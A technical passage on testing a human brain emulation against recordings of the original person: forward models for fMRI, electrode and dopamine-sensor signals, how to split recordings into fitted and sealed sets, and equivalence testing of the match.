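Rauscher and colleagues found that the effect of norepinephrine varied across the cortex, whereas Landemard's group found the same relationships everywhere. The two results may be compatible if norepinephrine is partly a proxy for the two groups of neurons, which Rauscher and colleagues did not separate. Either way, a model without neuromodulation could reproduce the firing of every cortical neuron and still give the wrong BOLD signal. A correlation of 0.60 also leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, although this was for spontaneous fluctuations. Averaging over many repeated trials would make a task response easier to predict.

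### When BOLD and oxygen use disagree

Researchers usually take a rise in BOLD to mean that neurons are more active and using more oxygen. The Balloon-Windkessel equations include this assumption, since in them, when activity is steady, a higher flow always means both a higher BOLD signal and more oxygen use. In the example above, flow rises by 30% and oxygen use by about 5%.

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested whether BOLD and oxygen use change in the same direction in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their lives. As well as recording ordinary fMRI, they estimated oxygen use from measurements of blood flow, blood volume and the share of oxygen that tissue removed from the blood. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD response, oxygen use moved in the opposite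 direction. During arithmetic, this happened in 31% of voxels where BOLD rose and 66% where it fell.

BOLD and oxygen use often changed in opposite directions in the default mode network, which overlaps with the vmPFC. In voxels that responded to both tasks, most of them in this network, BOLD rose by 0.32% and oxygen use by 3.5% during the memory task. During the arithmetic task, BOLD fell by 0.29% but oxygen use still rose by 1.7%. Blood flow barely changed, so the tissue apparently met its extra demand by taking more oxygen from about the same amount of blood.

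The 40% figure is probably too high. A reanalysis, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, found that estimates of oxygen use varied so much between participants that 77.2% of voxels could not be reliably classified as agreeing or disagreeing. Where BOLD rose, 26% of voxels showed reliable agreement and only 0.4% reliable disagreement. Where BOLD fell, the figures were 1.7% and 14.6%. One reviewer objected that an unclear result is not evidence of agreement, since oxygen use might not have changed in some of the unclassified voxels.

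The safest reading is that a rise in BOLD usually accompanies a rise in oxygen use, but a fall in BOLD is hard to interpret. This makes responses to losses and missing rewards less reliable for checking an emulation than responses to wins. Neither analysis covered the ventral striatum. Where blood flow and oxygen use don't change together, the standard equations could give the wrong sign. Operators could avoid this by simulating the neurons' energy use separately from blood flow and calculating deoxyhaemoglobin from both, but they would need to know how much blood flow increases in each region, which a wiring diagram also doesn't contain.

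### How far dopamine drives the striatal signal

A forward model for the accumbens also has to represent dopamine's effect on the blood signal. Animal experiments have produced almost every possible answer.

In *Prefrontal cortical regulation of brainwide circuit dynamics and reward-related behavior* (2016), Ferenczi and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats while scanning the whole brain. The stimulation increased activity in the striatum. Making the medial prefrontal cortex more excitable weakened this response, so the size of a striatal signal can depend on the cortex as well as on dopamine.

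Brocka, Helbing and colleagues (2018), in *Contributions of dopaminergic and non-dopaminergic neurons to VTA-stimulation induced neurovascular responses*, separated the effects of dopamine neurons from those of neighbouring neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies the accumbens with dopamine. They concluded that the BOLD response in reward regions came mainly from neurons that do not release dopamine. Activating only the dopamine neurons produced much weaker responses.

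In 2020, Nan Li and Alan Jasanoff combined fMRI with a sensor that made dopamine visible to the scanner. When they stimulated a reward pathway in rats, dopamine changed the duration of the fMRI response across much of the striatum, but not its size. *Functional PET/MRI reveals active inhibition of neuronal activity during optogenetic activation* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, another part of the rat midbrain, lowered the BOLD signal in the regions those neurons supply.

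Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. The experiment that found a decrease used ten-minute blocks, with the light on for a minute at a time, whereas a natural burst of dopamine lasts a fraction of a second. Dopamine also excites striatal neurons through D1 receptors and inhibits them through D2 receptors, so the balance of excitation and inhibition could differ between regions and between short and long stimulation.

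In *Dopamine release effects on striatal blood oxygenation and whole brain plasticity*, Lawen, Succi and colleagues came closer to natural conditions by measuring dopamine and BOLD together in awake mice learning to associate a cue with a reward. The two signals were closely correlated in the accumbens, and their timing shifted similarly as the mice learned. But this doesn't show that dopamine caused the BOLD response, because a reward also activates other inputs to the accumbens.

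The human evidence is less encouraging. Lohrenz and colleagues found that dopamine reversed after small bets but striatal BOLD did not. *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases* reports that changes in striatal BOLD did not correlate significantly with changes in dopamine when people took methylphenidate, a stimulant that raises dopamine.

On this evidence, operators should not convert simulated dopamine directly into BOLD. They could instead let it act on the simulated receptors and calculate BOLD from the resulting neural activity. They might also need to adjust the response function, since *Chemogenetic inhibition of dopaminergic neurons reduces stimulus-induced dopamine release* reports that reducing dopamine release in animals altered this function in the prefrontal cortex.

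Operators could replay a baseline session in the emulation with dopamine release held constant, which nobody could do in the original person. They could then see how much the synthetic BOLD signal in the accumbens changed. If it hardly changed, a good match between the person's and the emulation's BOLD signals would be poor evidence that the emulation's dopamine system was right.

### Field potentials

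The forward model for an electrode starts from the currents that flow through neurons' membranes. If tissue conducts equally well everywhere, the voltage at a point is

φ = (1 / 4πσ) × (I₁/d₁ + I₂/d₂ + I₃/d₃ + …)

where I₁ is the current leaving one small piece of membrane, d₁ is that piece's distance from the electrode, and σ is the tissue's conductivity, about 0.3 siemens per metre in grey matter. Currents flowing into a neuron count as negative. Researchers call this the volume-conductor formula.

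Suppose one nanoampere enters a neuron 50 micrometres from the electrode and leaves it 150 micrometres from the electrode. The entering current contributes −5.3 microvolts and the leaving current +1.8, for a total of −3.5 microvolts. If the electrode is a millimetre farther away along the same line, the total is about 160 times smaller, at −0.02 microvolts, because the two distances are nearly equal and the contributions almost cancel.

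The total current entering a neuron equals the total leaving it. Many large brain simulations treat each neuron as a single point, so all its currents are the same distance from the electrode and the formula gives a field potential of exactly zero. An emulation needs neurons with a shape to produce a field potential. Electron microscopy would give its builders that shape, including the position of every branch.

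Existing software can do most of the calculation. NEURON simulates branched neurons and their membrane currents, and LFPy uses those currents to calculate the voltage at electrodes inside the brain or on its surface. BioNet, from the Allen Institute, does the same for large networks. hybridLFPy replays the spikes from a network of point neurons into detailed neurons, then calculates the voltage from the detailed neurons' currents.

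Because the electrode and the neurons stay still, software can calculate the effect of distance once and reuse it. *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent method for scalp electrodes, where a fixed table of weights converts activity in each brain region into a voltage at each sensor. For an implanted contact, operators would average the voltage over the contact's surface, subtract the voltage at the reference contact and apply the amplifier's filters. If the analysis of the person's recordings used the strength of fast activity, operators would extract it from the synthetic voltage in the same way.

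The main simplification is treating conductivity as uniform. White matter conducts better along its fibres than across them, fluid-filled spaces conduct better than grey or white matter, and the electrode itself obstructs the current. Operators can use a more detailed conductivity map made from the original's MRI scans, but this slows the calculation.

The main neurons of the accumbens branch in all directions, so much of their electric field cancels out at a distance. In 2017, James Carmichael and colleagues found that a fast rhythm recorded in the ventral striatum of rats came from the neighbouring piriform cortex, which processes smells. A simulation of the accumbens alone could therefore miss much of what an electrode there records.

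### Dopamine sensors

The simplest standard equation for dopamine in a small patch of striatum balances release against reuptake by transporters, proteins that carry dopamine back into cells:

dC/dt = R − V_max × C / (K_m + C)

C is the dopamine concentration outside the cells and R is the release rate, which depends on how often the dopamine neurons fire and how much dopamine each spike releases. V_max is the fastest rate at which the transporters can remove dopamine, and K_m is the concentration at which they work at half that rate. A fuller version adds diffusion, because dopamine drifts away from where it was released.

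When dopamine is scarce compared with K_m, the transporters remove it at a rate of V_max/K_m times its concentration. With illustrative values of 200 nanomolar for K_m and 1,000 nanomolar per second for V_max, 22% of the extra dopamine from a small burst remains after 0.3 seconds. In someone with half as many working transporters, 47% remains, so the same firing leaves about twice as much dopamine at that moment. A wiring diagram would show where the dopamine neurons end but not how many working transporters they have. Builders might be able to count transporters by staining the preserved tissue, and they would also need to account for any drug that blocks them, such as methylphenidate.

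Calculating C is not enough, because the original's dopamine levels are only estimates from a sensor's current. Operators could simulate the whole process:

1. Place a virtual fibre where the real one was and calculate the average concentration at its surface.
2. Ten times a second, calculate the current that a voltage sweep would produce. This is the fibre's large background current, plus C times the current that one unit of dopamine adds at each voltage, plus the contributions of serotonin and acidity, plus noise. Researchers can measure most of these by putting the original fibre, or a similar one, in known solutions.
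3. Feed the simulated current into the same statistical model that estimated the original person's dopamine.
4. Rescale and average the estimates exactly as in the human analysis.

If the statistical model sometimes mistakes a change in acidity for dopamine, the full procedure introduces that error into the results for both the original and the emulation, provided that the emulation also simulates acidity. Stopping after the first step would be easier, but it would compare the emulation's true dopamine level with the original's estimated one, so the error would affect only the original. Neither method can reproduce changes to the fibre inside the brain or damage to the surrounding tissue unless someone measured them.

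### Comparing signals or inferred neural activity

The approach so far converts the emulation's simulated neural activity into the signal an instrument would record. Researchers could also infer the original's neural activity from their recording and compare it with the emulation's simulated activity. This is appealing because motives depend on neural activity rather than on the changes in blood that fMRI measures.

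Inferring neural activity from an fMRI signal is much less reliable than predicting the signal from neural activity, because the slow blood response smooths out rapid changes. With the five-second curve from the earlier example, activity that rises and falls every ten seconds keeps 37% of its strength in the BOLD signal, relative to steady activity, while activity that rises and falls every four seconds keeps only 2.4%. To recover the faster rhythm, researchers would have to multiply that part of the signal by about 42, which would amplify the noise in it equally.

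Practical methods limit the noise by adding assumptions, for example that activity comes in a few short bursts, so the inferred activity depends partly on those assumptions. Bae and Cha trained their method entirely on simulated brains, where they knew the true activity. On simulated data from six regions, it correctly identified 65% of connections as excitatory, inhibitory or absent, compared with 47% for an established method. It still misidentified about a third of connections, even though the test simulations were made to resemble the training data.

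Bae and colleagues also derive a limit on how far such errors can spread. In simplified form, it is

final error ≤ error with the true activity + L × error in the inferred activity

where L is the most that the final result can change for each unit of error in the activity. If L is 2 and the inferred activity is typically off by 0.1, the inference can add up to 0.2 to the error of the final result. But nobody can measure the error in the inferred activity without knowing the true activity, which for the original person would be gone. Their method also covers only the cortex, so it would not help with the ventral striatum.

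Some information is lost however good the method is. Suppose the blood response equals 3 times the activity of one group of neurons plus the activity of another. A response of 3 could mean one unit of activity in the first group, three units in the second, or many other combinations. In *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026), Carandini told the Simons Foundation that his group can predict blood volume from neural activity "in a rock-solid way", but that fMRI researchers can't reliably infer neural activity from the blood response.

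Comparing the instrument's signals doesn't restore the lost information. If the emulation produced its response of 3 with the wrong group of neurons, the synthetic signal would still match. The advantage is that nobody has to guess which group was active in the original. The main errors come from the blood-vessel values, and they also affect attempts to infer neural activity, which require the same response function. Operators can see how much these errors matter by running the forward model many times with different plausible delays and strengths, which would give a range of synthetic signals.

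For fMRI and dopamine sensors, researchers should therefore compare the person's measured signals with those computed from the emulation. Single-neuron recordings are the main exception. Because these show individual spikes, researchers could compare the original neuron's firing almost directly with that of its simulated counterpart, if they could find the neuron in the map. They would still need the volume-conductor formula to check that the electrode would have picked up that neuron and that the software would have distinguished its spikes from those of its neighbours.

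## Which recordings to fit the model to and which to hold back

A brain scan would leave many of an emulation's settings unknown, so its builders would want to calibrate it by adjusting its free parameters until its output fits recordings from the original person. They would also want to test it against recordings, but these two uses conflict. If the builders adjust the simulated accumbens until it responds to money as the original's did, a match in that response no longer shows that the emulation would have got it right without that adjustment. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to serve both purposes, which works only if the builders keep some of them out of the fitting.

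### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Suppose the baseline has 24 sessions of 90 minutes, with an image of 100,000 voxels every two seconds. That makes about 6.5 billion numbers, many nearly the same as their neighbours. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or more than 15,000 for each number. Builders could not fit every synapse separately, so they would have to share parameters, for example by using one value for all synapses of the same type in a region.

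Even a small model can match the recordings with the wrong parameters. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that controls stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs, each with a different combination of neuron properties and synapse strengths. More than 400,000 of them produced a realistic rhythm, although their settings differed widely. This is called parameter degeneracy. A wiring map reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (2017), Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues note that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections.

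The same problem could affect reward signals. Imagine that the accumbens response is a weighted sum of dopamine's effect and input from the cortex, and that a win raises both by 1. Two versions of an emulation have different weights:

| Version | Weight on dopamine | Weight on cortical input | Response to a win | Response if a drug halves dopamine's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
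| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

One session with the drug would help the builders choose between A and B, but recording more wins would not, because the two inputs rise together on every win.

### How many neurons researchers need to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested how well recordings of a few neurons can predict the activity of the rest when the wiring is known. In each test, an artificial network, the teacher, stood in for a real brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers used real wiring from flies, one from a circuit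 for movement in larvae and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others well above chance, but only with the wiring map. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly how many independent patterns combine to produce it), not on the size of the network. For example, much of the activity in the fly's direction system reflects a single angle, so a few neurons reveal a lot about the others.

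This is encouraging, since nobody could record more than a tiny fraction of a brain's 86 billion neurons. But nobody knows how many patterns make up the activity behind a person's motives, and a gambling task would produce only some of them. The students also had the advantage of being the same kind of network as their teachers. An emulation's equations would only approximate a living brain, and most of its baseline would come from voxels that each pool many thousands of neurons.

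### Calibrating without the person's reward recordings

Builders could reduce the conflict by estimating some parameters from other donors or from animals. The relationship between a synapse's size and its strength, for example, might be similar enough across people for this to work. Builders would need datasets with both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues find are exceptionally rare. One of the few is MICrONS, from the visual cortex of a mouse. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that MICrONS includes nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons with both kinds of data.

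Another option is to fit the model to what a circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, started from the fly's wiring and adjusted the unknown parameters until the network could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with neural measurements from 26 studies, which could serve as a test because the training used no neural recordings. For some analyses, however, the researchers chose among several trained networks by comparing them with known neural responses, so those responses are not a fully independent test of the chosen networks.

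Builders of a human emulation could fit some parameters to the original person's choices and hold back the brain signals for testing. They could then no longer use those choices to test the emulation.

### Six kinds of held-out data

Held-out data are recordings that the builders have not used to build or adjust the model. Information about these recordings can still reach the model indirectly, which researchers call data leakage. The less the held-out recordings resemble the ones used for fitting, the harder the test usually is. Here are six kinds of held-out data, roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

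**Other trials from the same session.** Trials from one session share the person's mood, head position and scanner, so a model can do well by learning what was peculiar to that session. Leakage is also hard to avoid because the blood response is slow. With the five-second response curve from the forward-model example, the response to one trial is still at 35% of its peak when the response to a trial four seconds later reaches its own peak. Researchers should hold back whole blocks of trials, with at least 15 seconds between blocks, and keep every showing of an item on the same side of the split.

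Testing the model on sessions it wasn't fitted to prevents it from passing by fitting one day's peculiarities, but a model that had only memorised the person's average response could still pass. Information from the test sessions can also leak into the model, often during data preparation. This happens if researchers use all the sessions to choose which voxels count as the accumbens or to rescale the signals.

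**Other bodily states.** Suppose someone's response to a win is 0.8% when rested and fed, 0.5% when short of sleep and 0.9% when hungry. Adding the two effects predicts 0.6% when the person is both tired and hungry. If the real figure is 0.4% and the emulation also gives 0.4%, it has captured an interaction between tiredness and hunger that simple addition misses. To prevent leakage, builders must not see data from any task in a tired and hungry session, because even a memory test could help them set how tiredness affects the model.

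**Other tasks.** A model fitted to lotteries would have to predict how the person learns about new symbols or responds to a friend's approval. In *Flow Matching with In-Context Priors for Out-of-Distribution Brain Dynamics* (2026), researchers applied a strict version of this test to a statistical model of fMRI signals. They divided the tasks into seven groups and, for each group, trained a new model from scratch on the other six. They also held back 100 people entirely. The model needs a short sample of each person's scan as context, so to prevent leakage they took it from before the task began or from a different task with the label hidden. Leakage can also come from tasks that are too similar, such as two games with the same coins and cues.

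Builders could fit the emulation to fMRI and hold back dopamine measurements or electrode recordings to test it. This could expose faults that fMRI misses, such as a wrong dopamine response to small bets. The test is much weaker if builders adjust the forward model for the electrode until the synthetic voltage looks right.

**A drug or brain stimulation** can separate causes that normally occur together, as in the example of A and B. In mice, researchers have trained networks on neural recordings and then compared the simulated and real effects of controlling cells with light. The networks' accuracy varied greatly with the method used to build them. Recordings made during such interventions would also be especially useful for fitting, because passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, as Zanichelli and colleagues warn. One compromise is to fit the model to one drug and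 test it on another that acts differently. If both drugs block the same receptor, the fitting data will already contain much of the answer to the test.

*Predicting Neuromodulation Outcome for Parkinson's Disease with Generative Virtual Brain Model* (2026) follows the right order for this last kind of test. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each patient's resting scan from before treatment, then used it to predict the response to stimulation. The patients came from two groups, of 51 and 55, that received different kinds of stimulation. Predicting the response to treatment is a more demanding test than reproducing resting connectivity, which the model did with a correlation of 0.948 after individual fitting.

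### Whole-brain models fitted to resting scans

Many personalised brain models fit resting functional connectivity, which describes how closely activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together while the person rests. Shahrzad and colleagues fitted such models to 100 people. They divided the cortex into 400 regions, giving 79,800 pairs. The simplest model used the same 20 parameters everywhere, while the others gave each of seven brain networks its own 20, or 140 in total.

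The models with 140 parameters could fit the data very well. The researchers then averaged the fitted parameters across the group and tested the averages on a person they had left out. The averages failed this test when the researchers had tuned all 140 parameters at once, but passed when they had tuned the same number of parameters in stages, network by network. Only one order of stages, starting with the networks furthest from the senses, also gave parameters that could predict people's reasoning ability and behavioural problems.

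Leaving a person out of the fitting data shows whether a model has learned something general about brains. An emulation also has to reproduce what is unusual about the original, which an average over other people can't contain. Its builders should therefore check whether parameters fitted to some of the original's sessions predict the others.

*Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation* tests for individual differences more directly, by calculating how much more each model resembles its own person than it resembles the others. Models did better on this measure when some connections could be negative, so that activity in one region reduced activity in another. But according to an earlier version of the study, *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species*, the researchers had adjusted the connection weights to fit each person's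 functional connectivity. A model fitted to Ana's scan ought to resemble that scan more than it resembles Ben's. Comparing the model with a scan of Ana from another day would be more informative.

### The Digital Twin Brain

The Digital Twin Brain, from Fudan University, is a far larger model fitted to one man's scans. Lu and colleagues ran it with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Each second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate, depending on how fast the neurons fired.

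The researchers fitted the model by data assimilation, a method that weather forecasters also use. The computer ran the model until the time of the next brain image, 0.8 seconds later, compared the synthetic BOLD signal with the recorded one, corrected the parameters and continued. To save computing time, the researchers fitted a network of 200 million neurons and used the resulting values to set up larger networks.

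*Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 20 billion neurons and without the cerebellum and brainstem. In most experiments with the two versions, the researchers fitted only one region to the recording and let its activity spread through the simulated connections.

| Version | What the person was doing | Region fitted to that recording | Average correlation across all voxels |
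|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | Resting | All regions | 0.93 |
| Whole brain | Rating pictures | Primary visual cortex | 0.53 |
| Cortex and subcortex | Resting | Thalamus | 0.62 |
| Cortex and subcortex | Rating sounds | Primary auditory cortex | 0.57 |

The 0.93 is the least informative of these figures. The method could adjust every voxel's settings at every image, so the model followed the recording rather than predicting it. The researchers also chose the time lag that gave the highest average correlation. Even a perfect emulation, running without corrections, would soon stop matching the recording moment by moment, because resting activity depends partly on chance and passing thoughts. A fairer test would stop the corrections and compare the model's lasting patterns, such as functional connectivity, with those in a later scan.

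The other three rows are better tests, because most of the voxels had to get their signals through the model's connections. Two findings suggest that those connections matter. In the picture task, regions with more connections to the visual cortex matched the recording better (r = 0.68). In the smaller version at rest, the match worsened as the researchers randomly replaced more long-range connections with local ones.

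The fitted region and the test regions still came from the same minutes of scanning, which allows leakage. Breathing and head movement affect the BOLD signal in many places at once, so a model that receives the real signal from the thalamus could match other regions partly by passing on that disturbance. The match was also weak in the subcortex, which matters most for reward because it includes the ventral striatum. The average correlation there was only 0.37 in the picture task.

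Fitting the model to more regions raises the average correlation but leaves fewer regions to test. In a version with one billion neurons, the average correlation at rest rose from 0.49 to 0.67 when the researchers fitted the vmPFC, hippocampus, insula and anterior cingulate cortex as well as the thalamus. Some of that rise must come from including more fitted voxels in the average. The vmPFC's match would also no longer count as a prediction, because the model was fitted to that region.

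Part of the picture task came close to testing value. The man rated how pleasant he found each of 30 pictures. Lu and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict his ratings from his real brain activity, then applied it to the synthetic activity. The resulting predictions correlated with his ratings at 0.575. With only 30 trials, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.27 to 0.77.

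This test also had no held-out data. The statistical model learned from the same 30 trials it later predicted, and the simulation received the man's real visual-cortex signal on each of them. If that signal already reflected how much he liked a picture, the simulation only needed to pass that information on. Researchers could avoid both problems by keeping some pictures out of the fitting entirely and giving an emulation the images themselves. The Digital Twin Brain can't yet take images, because its builders had no suitable model for turning them into neural input.

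More recent plans would use even more of the recordings for fitting. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang, which proposes continually updating digital twins with new measurements and checking and correcting them against the living brain. This would suit a doctor who wants the best possible forecast for a patient. But correcting the model against a test recording turns it into a fitted one, so researchers would have to save the model's prediction before each correction.

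### Testing a reduced model

Builders might not be able to calibrate a full emulation directly. Bossard and colleagues report that a spiking model of one human hemisphere, with only millions of neurons, needs about 200 core-hours to produce ten seconds of activity. Calibration can take thousands of runs. It takes less computation to tune a reduced model, which replaces the neurons in each region with a few equations for their average behaviour, and then transfer the settings to the detailed one.

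Bossard and colleagues treat a reduced model's faithfulness to the detailed simulator and its empirical adequacy, meaning how well it matches real data, as separate benchmarks. A model can have either quality without the other.

Suppose the original's accumbens response to a win was 0.5%, and the reduced model also gives 0.5%, but the full emulation gives 0.3% with the same settings. The reduced model is then adequate but not faithful, and its success is weak evidence about the emulation. If both models gave 0.3%, the reduced model would be faithful, and the builders could use it to look for the fault in the emulation or the forward model.

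Testing faithfulness uses none of the baseline, because both models run on a computer. Bossard and colleagues found mathematically that an established reduction had left out a term as important as some it kept, and that the omission changed its predictions about how activity fluctuates in small populations. They checked their correction against exact solutions of the underlying equations, without any brain data. Only testing adequacy requires recordings from the original, and the final test should use the full emulation.

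### Dividing one archive

Take the plan for 24 sessions, with three for each combination of sleep, food and time of day. Suppose that every session included all the reward tasks, a few minutes of rest, some flashing patterns and a breath-holding test. The volunteer also had one session after taking methylphenidate, which raises dopamine, and one PET scan of dopamine production. The builders and an independent party could divide the archive like this:

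| Use | Sessions | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 6, one from each combination except the two in which the person was both tired and hungry | Rest, flashing patterns, lotteries, waiting to win money, choices that can end in losses |
| Choosing between versions | 6 more from the same combinations | The same tasks |
| Sealed | The other 12, including all 6 tired and hungry sessions | The same tasks |
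| Sealed | All 24 | Learning about symbols, bidding for items, imagining meetings with acquaintances |
| Sealed | The methylphenidate session and the PET scan | Everything |

Recordings from the symbol and bidding tasks are held back from fitting in every session because these tasks are the most personal. If the emulation showed the original person's learning rate without having been fitted to any learning task, it would be hard to attribute the match to calibration.

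The builders would first set the general parameters from other brains, then use the six fitting sessions to estimate the rest. They could also estimate the timing and strength of the accumbens's blood response from those sessions, but they should not adjust either one again for the test. Otherwise, they could double the strength and hide that the emulation responded half as strongly as the original.

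The builders should not try to match the first six sessions perfectly. If one session has an ICC of 0.15, an average of six has a reliability of only 0.51, so about half of the variation between people's averages does not reflect lasting differences between them. The second group of six sessions would help the builders decide when to stop fitting. Once further fitting improves the match to the first group but not to the second, the model is probably learning noise.

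The builders would also use the second group to compare versions of the emulation, such as one with more detailed neurons or a different rule for dopamine release. Picking the version with the highest score makes that score too high. Suppose 20 versions each have a true score of 0.50, and chance typically moves a measured score by 0.05. The highest of the 20 measured scores will be about 0.59 on average. That version's score on the sealed sessions should fall back towards 0.50.

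Splitting the recordings into fitted and sealed sessions leaves less data for both the fitting and the test. For a task that appears in both sets, the test has 12 sessions instead of 24, which lowers the reliability of the volunteer's average from 0.81 to 0.68 if the ICC is 0.15. The emulation may also be worse than if the builders had fitted it to every session. They could fit a second copy to the whole archive after the test, but the test result would apply only to the first copy.

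The independent party should encrypt the sealed recordings as soon as the researchers make them. A project that published all its data, as Stanford hopes to, could not seal them later. Before the test, the party could release the breath-holding results from the sealed sessions, because the builders need them for the forward model, but not the reward responses or the volunteer's choices. Once the builders had finished, they would give the party frozen copies of the emulation, the forward model and the analysis code, and the party would run the sealed sessions on the emulation.

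The choices would be hard to keep secret because an accurate emulation would remember making them, and the builders could ask it what it had bid for the sailing trip. Brain signals are safer because the original person never knew how strongly their accumbens had responded, unless somebody showed them the results. The party should therefore base the sealed test mainly on brain signals and keep a record of every conversation between the builders and the emulation.

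If the emulation failed, the builders would want to study the sealed recordings to find out why, but any recordings they used to repair it could no longer serve as an independent test of the repaired version. The party holding the recordings could prepare for this by opening only half of the sealed sessions for each task at first and keeping the rest for a second attempt. The methylphenidate session and the PET scan can't be divided so easily, so that party should save them until the emulation has passed the other tests.

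## Judging whether the signals match, and tracing a mismatch

After running the sealed sessions on the emulation, the independent party would have two sets of signals that were similar but not identical. Failing to find a significant difference between them would not show that they match, because a weak enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two things.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

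Suppose the original's accumbens response to winning money averaged 0.50% in the sealed sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.20% between sessions. Operators can rerun the emulation until its average has almost no random error, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the original. With only three sessions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.50 percentage points on either side of the measured difference. An emulation that responded at 0.10%, a fifth of the original's level, would not differ significantly from the original. If the lack of a significant difference counted as a match, planners could make a match more likely by recording fewer sessions.

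*Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) found this mistake in large projects that repeated published experiments. One cancer biology project counted a "null result" as successfully repeated if neither the original study nor the new one found a significant effect. By that rule, 11 of 15 succeeded. Pawel and colleagues then checked whether both studies had shown the effect was small. Even with a generous definition of small, only 4 of the 15 passed, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

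A proposed standard for brain models has a similar weakness. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should be no further from a brain, on some chosen measure, than one brain is from another. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. With three people, there are three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. The smallest two-sided p-value a rank-sum test can give for two groups of three is 0.10, so every model would pass the significance test, and only the second condition could rule out a bad one.

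### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the emulation. The steps are:

1. Before opening the sealed recordings, choose a margin, Δ, such that any smaller difference would be too small to matter.
2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the emulation and the original.
3. Declare the two equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

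Checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin is the same as doing two one-sided tests, one to rule out a response that is too low and one to rule out a response that is too high. Each test has a 5% error rate, which is why the interval is 90% rather than 95%. An emulation whose true difference is as large as the margin will pass at most 5% of the time.

Here is the earlier example with a margin of 0.10:

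| Sessions | Emulation's response | Significantly different at 5%? | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10% | No | −0.74 to −0.06 | No |
| 12 | 0.47% | No | −0.13 to +0.07 | Not shown |
| 30 | 0.47% | No | −0.09 to +0.03 | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same emulation. More recording helps a good emulation pass an equivalence test, whereas in an ordinary significance test it only makes any difference easier to detect.

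Choosing the margin is the hard part. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) describes the long-established rule for generic drugs. Researchers compare how much of the drug reaches the blood from the generic and from the original product, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages must fall between 80% and 125%. These limits come from a clinical judgement about how much difference is acceptable. Nobody can yet make that judgement about reward signals, because nobody knows how far someone's accumbens response can fall before they want something noticeably less. Researchers could start to find out by scanning living people repeatedly and measuring how much the response changes when their bids change.

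Some drugs vary so much within one person that even two doses of the original product might not match. *Implementation of a Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence Approach* (Davit, Chen and colleagues, 2012) puts the threshold for a highly variable drug at 30% variation within a person. The response in the example varies by 40%. For such drugs, regulators can scale the limits to the original product's variability, so the generic only has to be about as close to the original as two doses of the original are to each other. The FDA's current guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), still covers this method.

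The same idea would suit an emulation, but noisy recordings would make the test easier to pass. In the example, a margin of half the standard deviation between sessions would be 0.10. If the original's sessions had varied by 0.60 instead of 0.20, the margin would be 0.30, and an emulation that responded at 0.25% could pass. The FDA's 2001 guidance dealt with this by also requiring the measured ratio to lie between 80% and 125%, which here would mean a response between 0.40% and 0.625%. The standard deviation is also an estimate, and *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that a test with a margin in standardised units has to allow for that uncertainty.

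### The noise ceiling

A perfect emulation would not reproduce the random noise in the original's recordings, so it could not get a perfect score. The highest score expected of a perfect model is called the noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate it from repeated measurements.

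Suppose the original looked at 100 items several times. Their measured responses to the items have a variance of 0.025, of which an estimated 0.016 is noise, based on how much responses to the same item differed between showings. The other 0.009 reflects real differences between items, so the reliability of the pattern is 0.009/0.025 = 0.36. This resembles an ICC, except that it compares one person's responses to many items instead of many people's responses to one task.

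If the operators averaged away the emulation's own random variation, a perfect emulation would correlate with the recording at √0.36 = 0.6, so an emulation that scored 0.54 would have reached 90% of the ceiling. If they ran a perfect emulation only once, with as much noise as the scanner had added, the expected correlation would be 0.36.

The ceiling depends on what counts as noise. Repeats on different days also vary with mood and tiredness, so they give a lower ceiling than repeats within a session. An emulation that started each session as tired and hungry as the original had been could reproduce some of those daily changes and beat the lower ceiling, but it should not reliably beat the higher one. If it did, the party should suspect that information about the sealed recordings had reached the builders, or that someone had overestimated the noise.

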